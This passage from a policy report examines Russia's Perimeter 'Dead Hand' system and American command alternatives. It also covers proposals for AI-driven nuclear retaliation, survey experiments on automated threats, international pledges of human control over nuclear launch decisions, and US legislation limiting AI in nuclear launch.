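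The documents are strong evidence of a large building project but much weaker evidence of what the new equipment does. *The Sunday Times* acknowledged that it could not confirm the purpose of particular parts of the site, according to BFM.ru's *The Times* (2026), and the Russian academician Arbatov told BFM.ru that foreign reports about the system were mostly conjecture.

Podvig accepts the evidence of an upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because the poster's chronology shows that the site was operating all along. Podvig also does not see the work as a sign of paranoia, since any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack. Others see more significance in the timing. *Russia has modernised its "Perimeter" nuclear retaliation system* (Yesina, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, quoted Lewis's view that Russia is worried about growing American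 capabilities, and a Norwegian military lecturer who connected the work with the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

The most important claim about human control comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He wrote in a newspaper for missile veterans that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. The Russian words differ in the same way as the English ones. In an automated mode a person makes the final decision with a machine's help, while in an automatic mode the launch can go ahead without a person's decision once the leadership has switched the system on and the conditions are met.

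Khalin was in a position to know, and his claim fits Podvig's view that the capability dates from the 1980s. But the claim is a single sentence from one retired officer, and it describes what the system can do. No public document shows that Russia has ever put Perimeter in automatic mode.

Russian politicians and state media have meanwhile mentioned the system quite freely:

- On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, told US President Donald Trump to remember how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be. Trump soon ordered nuclear submarines to deploy, according to LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets*.
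- In September 2026 the military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok told the state broadcaster's news site that an enemy who paralysed the leadership would never escape retaliation, because Perimeter would set the nuclear forces in motion. Tyulyubaeva (2026), in *Expert Khodarenok explains the purpose of the Russian "Perimeter" system*, reported the remarks.
- In December 2026 a Belarusian state newspaper dismissed the *Sunday Times* article as propaganda while calling Perimeter's existence "a confirmed fact". The article, SB News' *Insurance against apocalypse*, also mentions Russia's airborne command posts.

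None of these statements explains who or what would give the order. Medvedev was making a threat, and Khodarenok is not an official. But the statements suggest that Moscow once hid Perimeter, perhaps to steady its own leaders, and now uses it to frighten other people.

### American answers to the same problem

American planners also had to consider what would happen if a first strike killed the president. Their main answer was to keep alive other people who could give or relay an order.

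From February 1961 to July 1990, the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, kept a command aircraft in the air at all times with a general on board. The aircraft was code-named Looking Glass because it mirrored the work of the headquarters on the ground. From the late 1960s, its crew could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio. The E-6B now does that job but does not fly around the clock.

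The United States also had command missiles. Under the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. A crew could record a launch order and fire the missile, which would broadcast the order to forces across a wide area. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

This was very similar to Perimeter in its engineering but quite different in its human control. An American command missile sent a message to crews, who would still have had to check it and turn their keys, whereas a Soviet one sent the launch order straight to the surviving silo missiles, which launched without their crews. The American system risked losing some of the retaliation if crews were dead or doubted the message. The Soviet system avoided that risk by removing the crews, who were the last people who might have refused to launch.

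The other American answer was to delegate authority in advance, with the president telling certain commanders when they could use nuclear weapons without asking. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that President Dwight Eisenhower approved such instructions in the late 1950s, allowing senior commanders to act if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. John F. Kennedy left the arrangement in place, and Lyndon Johnson narrowed it in 1968. It is not publicly known whether any such delegation is in force today.

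The rule that only the president may order nuclear use has had exceptions, each made by a president. Britain still has a similar practice. Every new prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in safes on board, and the instructions may be to hold fire.

Delegation is dangerous because it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Vipin Narang's warning about "rogue military officers". But a commander can still consider facts that the president did not anticipate. Perimeter, as the Soviet Union ran it, also delegated the launch decision, but to officers in a bunker instead of senior commanders. The automatic version would have replaced those officers with a list of conditions for launch.

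That makes it harder to say what human-only authority rules out. A leader who switches on an automatic system has in a sense decided in advance to use nuclear weapons if certain conditions are met. Whether the pledges of human control forbid this depends on their wording. In practice, the human part of the decision comes before the facts are known, and nobody can revise it once they are.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

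In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own automatic system. They made the proposal in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article in the online journal *War on the Rocks*, and argued for it again in a later piece, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

Lowther and McGiffin argued that the hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones that Russia and China were developing could shorten the time between detection and impact. A first strike might then cripple the American command system before the president could respond, or force the president to decide too quickly to decide well. An enemy who believed that a strike could succeed in this way would be more tempted to try it. They therefore wanted an AI-based system that could detect an attack and direct the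 response at machine speed, following decisions the president had made in advance. If the enemy knew that retaliation was certain, it would gain nothing by killing the president.

Many of the replies concern reliability. In their review of the debate, Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including those who are fairly optimistic about military AI, see substantial risk in taking people out of the decision. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and there are no examples of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. It is also hard to see why such a system reaches a given conclusion, so errors may go unnoticed that would be noticed in a system with fixed rules like Perimeter. Ordinary automation also fails, as when a flight-control program on Boeing's 737 MAX caused fatal crashes.

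The speed that Lowther and McGiffin wanted is also an argument against their proposal. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but people would have no comparable chance to correct a mistaken nuclear launch. A system fast enough to respond before a hypersonic missile arrived would act too quickly for anyone to check its decisions. Opponents also warn that a hacker might provoke a launch to start a war between two other countries, or disable the system just before an attack.

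The proposal also conflates two problems that need different machines. If the worry is that an attack will kill the president, speed hardly matters. Perimeter could wait for nuclear explosions because its designers expected to retaliate after the attack. The United States already has submarines that would survive a first strike and aircraft that can pass them an order. It could improve these arrangements without letting a machine decide whether to launch.

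A system like Perimeter does not help to save missiles in their silos when warning times are short. To save them, a machine would have to launch on sensor reports, before anything had exploded. That would be launch on warning without the president, and it would be subject to the same false alarms. Lowther and McGiffin are right that shrinking warning times put a president in an impossible position. Automating the response would remove the president from that position, but it would not make the warnings more reliable.

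The case for automatic retaliation would be stronger for a country with a small arsenal and no submarines at sea, whose leaders might reasonably fear that one strike could destroy both them and their weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz mention this possibility, which is worrying because such a country would probably also have fewer and worse sensors for deciding when to fire.

### The temptation to tie one's own hands

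The debate over an American dead hand is about defence, but Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a government could also use automation to bully other states. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite destruction in return. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver can still swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might be the nuclear equivalent, because the fact that retaliation is suicidal would not stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to take that into account.

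They tested the idea with three preregistered survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in the UK and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch decision. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

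Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it. The first two studies surveyed members of the public, each of whom read one version. The second study dropped a sentence stating outright that a computer would make the final decision, which weakened the contrast between the versions. The third study surveyed members of parliament. Because there were so few of them, each read both versions, in random order.

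| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

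In the first study, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it, depending on the version.

In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz summarised the work in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, writing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first study clearly found both effects. The second found that automated threats were more credible but found no clear effect on willingness to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, even though they did not think Russian nuclear use was more likely. That result fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they find the threat more credible.

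Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automatic system would give them a better excuse to give voters for retreating. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't show which is right. The nine-point effect is also fairly uncertain because only 117 MPs took part, and reading the two versions one after the other may have led some of them to exaggerate the difference.

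The scenario also makes the threat more likely to work than it might be in a real crisis, because intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched the system on. In reality, they might not know. MPs who support sending aircraft in a survey also don't have to live with the result, so their answers are only a rough guide to what they would advise in a crisis.

The experiment is still evidence that automation could benefit the state that adopts it. The public samples showed none of the drawbacks for Russia that Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted. Automating the threat did not make respondents significantly more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending or more opposed to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that no state should adopt such a system. But a leader who cares more about winning the confrontation than about the risk of an accident has a reason to give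 up control and to do so publicly.

That leader might not need to build the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that claiming to have switched on an automatic system could work as long as the other side thinks the claim might be true. Foreign governments would find the claim very hard to check, because whether a launch order needs an officer's approval may depend on one setting in a bunker under a mountain.

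## International pledges of human control, from Lima to Shenzhen

No treaty bars Russia from setting Perimeter to launch without an officer, or another country from building a similar system. Since 2022, governments have instead issued political statements about human control. These short statements differ mainly in how much of the launch process they cover.

### The three-power formula

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The 1968 treaty recognises those three, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states, commits them to negotiate towards disarmament, and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In the paper, the three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The American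 Nuclear Posture Review of the same year contains almost the same words.

Each of the three governments can decide for itself which actions count as "critical", but the wording still covers well more than the launch order. If a president relied on an AI system's attack warning that no person had checked, the government would struggle to claim that humans had been involved in every critical action.

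Three countries made the pledge in a working paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, which never adopted it. Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, and the 2022 conference ended without a final document because Russia objected. The treaty's members met again in New York in April and May 2026 under the same rule, which lets any one of them keep a sentence out of the final document.

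The United States also tried to spread the pledge through a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department published in February 2023 and invited other countries to endorse. The first version called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed from November 2023 left this out. It kept general guidance on military AI, such as being able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding. More than fifty countries eventually endorsed it, but Russia and China did not.

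The sentence probably made signatures harder to win. Most of the countries the State Department wanted to sign have no nuclear weapons, and many of them dislike any text that seems to accept other countries' arsenals as permanent. The next attempt fits this explanation. In September 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul. The Blueprint brought back the "informing and executing" formula but added that it did not prejudice the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. Like the 2023 declaration, it has no legal force. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the text.

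### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they agreed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government reported both points too. The two presidents signed nothing, so the agreement consists of matching sentences in separate press releases.

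Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters the same day that the two countries had never made such a statement before (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried about the long-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI failing to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He saw the principle of human control as a straightforward place to start, which the two governments could build on.

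Sullivan also distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, from nuclear risk reduction, which covers all the practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculations. The distinction helps explain why China agreed. Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The Lima sentence did not require China to give up any weapons or disclose anything about them.

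Another reporter asked what had changed since China turned down the Seoul text. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing and said only that the two governments now had an agreement they had lacked at their previous summit, in Woodside, California.

Part of the answer may be that the Lima sentence covers only the decision, while the Seoul formula also covers "informing and executing" it. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe China as developing the ability to launch on warning, which depends on fast processing of sensor data. A government building such a system has a reason to avoid promises about how people will be involved in it. This is a guess about Chinese motives, and Beijing might have disliked many other parts of the Blueprint.

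The Lima sentence is almost certainly not binding in international law. A government's public statement can be binding without a treaty if the government intends to be bound. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself when its president and ministers announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In Lima, the two leaders affirmed only "the need" to maintain human control, which is a weaker promise than the French officials' statement of what their country would do.

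Even as a political commitment, the sentence might not have outlasted Biden's term. A reporter asked whether the White House had any assurance that President-elect Donald Trump would implement it. "No, obviously not," said Sullivan, adding that each new administration makes its own decisions.

### The vote at the United Nations

A year later, most of the world's governments endorsed a much broader rule, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), was the UN General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The demand applies to all of NC3, with or without AI.

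The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI-equipped command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to report to relevant international forums, voluntarily and without prejudice to their national security, on how they carry out those policies, and it called for work on "common understandings" and confidence-building measures.

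The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). A month earlier the First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

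Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, collected the reasons that the nuclear-armed states gave.

| State | Vote | Reason, according to Mennesson and Harjani |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
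| Israel, North Korea | Against | None given |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasoning of the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out AI risks beyond nuclear command, and ignored differences in how states run their command systems and what they disclose |
| India | Abstained | None given |

Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, even when they contain the word "demands". So it is a little strange that some states opposed this one even though they accept human control of the launch decision.

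The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution acknowledges that AI could help only with disarmament, such as by verifying that a state has dismantled its weapons. It doesn't mention that AI might catch a false alarm or a faulty sensor. A government that hopes to use AI this way would not want to endorse a text that presents AI in nuclear command purely as a danger.

The resolution also covers far more than the Lima sentence, which applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Much of the command system already runs without anyone approving each step. Because the Assembly did not define "oversight", a government could argue that officers watching the displays are overseeing the system. Its critics could argue just as well that large parts of the system do not comply with the resolution.

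Disclosure was probably a problem too. The request to report on implementation was voluntary, but a state that declined would face questions about why. Nuclear command is among the most closely guarded government secrets, partly because an enemy who understood it would know what to attack. Pakistan's complaint about differences in disclosure suggests that this was a concern.

None of this fully explains the British and French votes. Both governments had already promised human involvement in "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which is nearly as broad as what the Assembly was asking for. The resolution even quotes that promise with apparent approval. Both seem to have objected less to the principle than to other states demanding it of them, in a text whose first line calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Russia openly based its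 objection on who should discuss the matter. China has never accepted the word "informing", so the scope of the text may have mattered more to it.

The American position had also shifted. The UN General Assembly resolution credited the "informing and executing" pledge to France and Britain alone, without explanation, although the United States had signed the same paper in 2022. On the day of the committee vote, the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024. Klare quotes the American delegation's warning that the broader text risked "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology. Although the warning was not about the nuclear resolution, it suggests that the Trump administration would have been reluctant to support almost any UN text on AI.

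The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026, so the First Committee could return to it that autumn. By then, Trump and Xi were directly discussing human control of AI.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel on AI safety and, according to the White House, to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

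China's account of the talks was vaguer. According to Xinhua's report on the September meeting, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together against its misuse. He also said people should keep control of the technology. The report does not mention a new channel, military AI or nuclear weapons, and it still uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

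Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting an Asia-Pacific summit. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has the fullest account of his remarks. Bessent said that "SI" (super intelligence) "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

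If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding is wider than the Lima sentence because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. It is also weaker, since a person can be involved in an operation without controlling it, for instance by typing in coordinates that a machine has chosen. Bessent did not say what makes an operation "major" or name nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would clearly be a major operation.

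The official Chinese account does not confirm an agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He made several other proposals, including cooperation against drugs and online fraud. The agreement Xinhua reported was to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. In the longer Chinese-language version, Trump proposes more cooperation on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence", but the text does not mention military operations or nuclear weapons.

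The two accounts do not contradict each other. Xi's words are in one sense broader than Bessent's, since they apply to all AI and refer to control rather than involvement. But the specific claim about military operations comes only from the American side, in a television interview with Bessent, the Treasury secretary. According to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

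Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and the three leaders issued a joint "declaration toward peace". They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt found no time frame for the dialogue and no arms-control commitments. Reuters reported that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the other subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts, but does not list AI.

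That was a missed opportunity, because Russia has joined none of the pledges on human control.

### Four cases

The Lima sentence is still the only wording on human control of nuclear weapons that both the United States and China have published as their own. The table tests it word by word against four arrangements and compares it with the 2022 formula. The fourth arrangement has two versions, depending on whether the orders go to people or to a machine. Neither text comes with an official interpretation, so the results are interpretations of the wording. Russia is not a party to either text, so the first case is a hypothetical in which the United States or China builds a system like the Soviet one.

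| Arrangement | Lima: "the decision" | 2022: "informing and executing" |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retaliation system with a human crew | Allowed if the crew decides | Doubtful, since missiles would fire without their own crews |
| AI that issues the attack warning | Not covered | Not allowed unless people stay involved |
| AI that ranks the president's options | Not covered in most cases | Covered, but the degree of involvement is unclear |
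| Standing orders to human commanders | Allowed | Allowed |
| Standing orders to a machine | Open to dispute | Not allowed |

An automatic retaliation system with a human crew would comply with the Lima sentence if the crew made the final decision to launch, as Perimeter's duty officers did in Soviet service. It would comply even if Podvig is right that such officers make little difference, because the sentence requires human control but not "meaningful" human control.

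The 2022 formula would be harder to satisfy, because the surviving silo missiles would launch without their crews, automating a very important step in executing a nuclear decision. A government might reply that the officers' order was the only critical action and that the rest was just transmission, but it would then have to explain why it ordinarily needs missile crews.

The Lima pledge does not restrict the use of AI to issue attack warnings, because a president who receives a warning can still decide to do nothing. The United States could let software take over the NORAD commander's role in assessing an attack and still claim to have kept its word. China could do the same as it builds up its own warning system.

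The Lima sentence is hard to read as a pledge of human control over the warning as well as the decision. Governments that wanted to include the warning already had wording for it, in the 2022 formula and in the Seoul Blueprint, and the Lima sentence omits that wording. It is still reasonable to argue that control of the decision ought to include some control of the warning, because a president who depends on an unchecked warning isn't really in control of the decision.

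An AI that ranks the president's options also appears to fall outside the sentence, because the president still chooses. But it is a closer case than the warning, because ranking is nearer to choosing. Suppose an AI system sorted the strike options and showed the president only the top one, with a recommendation to approve it before the missiles landed. The president could refuse, but the AI would have made most of the choice. As AI does more of the choosing, human control at some point becomes a formality, and the Lima text does not specify that point.

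Software that lists five options in order of expected civilian deaths is well short of that point. A staff officer who prepares a briefing also decides what to put first, and nobody thinks the officer has taken over the president's authority. The 2022 formula does cover the ranking, since the ranking helps inform the decision. The formula requires human "involvement", which might mean an officer checking every option or an officer approving the software once a year.

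Standing orders such as Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders and the British prime ministers' letters to submarine captains easily satisfy the Lima sentence, because one person decides in advance and another decides later whether the conditions are met. The sentence requires a human but does not specify which one, so a president could delegate authority to use nuclear weapons to a hundred officers without violating it.

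The pledge is difficult to apply to a leader who switches on a fully automatic launch system in advance. The better reading seems to be that the pledge rules this out, because *maintaining control* over a decision suggests more than having made it once. A person who controls something can change it, and a leader who is dead or whose communications are down cannot call off the machine. But a government that wanted an automatic system could argue that the leader made the decision personally by switching it on, since the pledge does not specify when the human must decide.

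Some of the gaps exist because vaguer wording was easier to agree on, and each government may have understood it differently. Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS raise the same problem with the UN resolution, noting that governments still have to define human control, decide what counts as oversight, and work out how to hold anyone accountable for secret systems.

### Whether the statements are worth anything

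Sceptics can point out that the two governments renounced something that neither was about to do. Sullivan himself saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI, and leaders usually want to keep the power to launch for themselves. Nobody can check whether a state is complying, and there is no penalty if it isn't. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, welcomed the three leaders' reaffirmation in Shenzhen but told Renshaw and Hunnicutt that "we need much more than rhetoric".

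Such reaffirmations can mean little. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states issued the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin publicly ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher state of alert.

But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had first agreed on the sentence in Geneva in 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and provided for inspections. The sentence did not cause the treaty, but it recorded a shared premise that officials on both sides could cite when they argued for going further. Sullivan hoped for something similar from the Lima pledge, which he called a foundation.

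There is some evidence that the Lima wording has had influence beyond the original statement. The UN General Assembly quoted it a year later and urged other states to make "similar explicit declarations". The Trump administration had no obligation to build on Biden's diplomacy, yet it presented human involvement as one of the main achievements of its Shenzhen trip. Six governments with nuclear weapons also voted against a non-binding statement about human control, which they had no need to do if such statements have no consequences. An RSIS analysis suggests that these states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create.

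A pledge might also matter in the situation Schwartz and Horowitz studied, where a leader gains from announcing that a computer will launch automatically. A government that had promised to keep the decision in human hands would have to break that promise openly to make the threat, and other governments could call it a violation whether or not the machine existed. This would not stop a desperate leader, but it would add a diplomatic penalty to a bluff that otherwise has almost no downside. Russia, whose politicians already invoke the "Dead Hand", has made no such promise.

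The Lima sentence is on balance worth having, mainly because it would make an openly automatic launch system embarrassing for the two countries with the most advanced AI. It does not cover automated warnings or advice, so it gives them no reason to be careful with either. The 2022 formula, which the American government once supported, covers both. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, according to AsiaOne. To turn Bessent's description of the Shenzhen understanding into a commitment, they could start by publishing the same text in both languages, with an explicit mention of nuclear weapons.

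## United States bills and policy on AI and nuclear launch

Since 2023, members of Congress have tried to write human control of nuclear launch into law, because a law is harder to undo than a political pledge, which a president can drop alone. The only provision they are known to have enacted is a statement of policy with no penalty. Most of the bills that go further would bar AI from deciding on a launch or carrying one out, which is less than the executive branch has already promised.

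### What the executive branch has promised

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an expert body set up by Congress, urged the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission regarded this as existing policy and wanted the affirmation included in the next Nuclear Posture Review.

The Biden administration's October 2022 review went further than the commission had asked, promising to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Read strictly, the promise requires a person to approve every critical step in telling the president about an attack and carrying out the president's order. But the review did not list those steps, and no court would enforce the promise.

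The Trump administration has maintained the promise. In its report to the May 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promised that a human would always be in the loop for both "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Five months earlier, it had voted against the UN resolution on the same subject.

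The new version omits the words "all actions critical to". That could make the promise stricter, because the government no longer gets to decide which actions are critical. It could also make the promise looser, because one officer somewhere in the warning process might now be enough to satisfy it. The administration probably meant to restate the policy rather than change it.

The Pentagon also has a general rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It allows such weapons if people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and senior officials review most of them before development and again before fielding. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves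 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined.

By itself, the directive does little to keep AI out of nuclear launch. Its definition of autonomous weapons excludes a missile that flies to coordinates a planner chose, and warning satellites and briefing software are not weapons. The directive matters here because several bills borrow its definitions and because its future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it.

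### The dispute with Anthropic

By then the Pentagon was in a public fight over who may limit its use of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

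In March the Pentagon cut the company off from its contracts and labelled it a supply chain risk, which led to a long court battle, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX accepted the Pentagon's terms for its classified networks.

The two sides were not arguing about nuclear launch. But if a supplier cannot set its own limits, the law is the main outside limit on how the Pentagon uses a model, and "any lawful use" includes everything Congress has not forbidden. In the following months, several Democratic senators introduced bills, most of which cover nuclear weapons as well as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

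### The provision that became law

Congress had already addressed AI and nuclear weapons once, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which set defence policy and spending limits. Section 1638 is the policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It names both the crews' checks on a launch order and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions.

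A "positive" action is one that somebody has to take, such as turning a key. Under this principle, a launch could not go ahead just because nobody had objected in time. This rules out a system in which a machine fires unless an officer stops it within thirty seconds. It also counts against an American version of Perimeter, in which silo missiles would launch without their crews.

Section 1638 is weak because it provides only that AI "should not" compromise the principle, with no consequence if it does. It also omits half of the 2022 promise, because it covers how people execute the president's decision but not how they inform it. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the measure in its statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* and described it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. The Quaker lobby group FCNL was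 less satisfied. In *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024), it called the provision a step in the right direction but warned that AI could still misread an adversary's signals in a crisis.

### The 2023 bill

The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* was the first attempt at a ban. Senator Ed Markey introduced it with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a Republican, backed the House version, which had 20 Democratic and 5 Republican co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*.

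The bill would have prohibited spending federal money to use an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. It relied on the definition of such a system that would be in Directive 3000.09 on the day the bill became law, so the Pentagon could have changed the scope of the ban by revising the directive before that day.

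Unlike most texts that use the phrase, the bill defined meaningful human control. It required a person to control the selection and engagement of targets, and the time, location and manner of use. This is a good definition for a drone, but for a nuclear launch it leaves out the information the person acts on. Under the bill, a president who picks a target and a time because an AI system falsely reported an attack still has meaningful human control.

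The bill's supporters presented it as a way to write the 2022 Posture Review into law, and its findings quote the review at length. The ban itself is much narrower, since it applies only to weapon systems. The broader statement that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon appears in the bill only as a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force.

One advantage of a spending ban is that federal officials who knowingly violate it can face discipline or even prosecution under the Antideficiency Act, although prosecutions are practically unheard of. But the bill forbade spending money only to use such a system, so the Pentagon could have developed an automatic launch system, tested it and left it switched off. The violation would have come at the moment of launch, when budget rules would probably have had little influence on anyone's decisions.

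The Senate bill never left committee, and it died on 3 January 2025 when that Congress ended, as BillTrack50's *S1394* (2023) records.

### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March, soon after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The bill would bar the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban.

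*AI Guardrails Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, says the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". The legal text, however, bans AI from *executing* a launch, which is a different step from deciding on one. If software chose to fire and human crews turned their keys in response, the Pentagon could argue that people had executed the launch. A judge would probably reject that argument given the bill's obvious purpose, but the text should not leave room for it.

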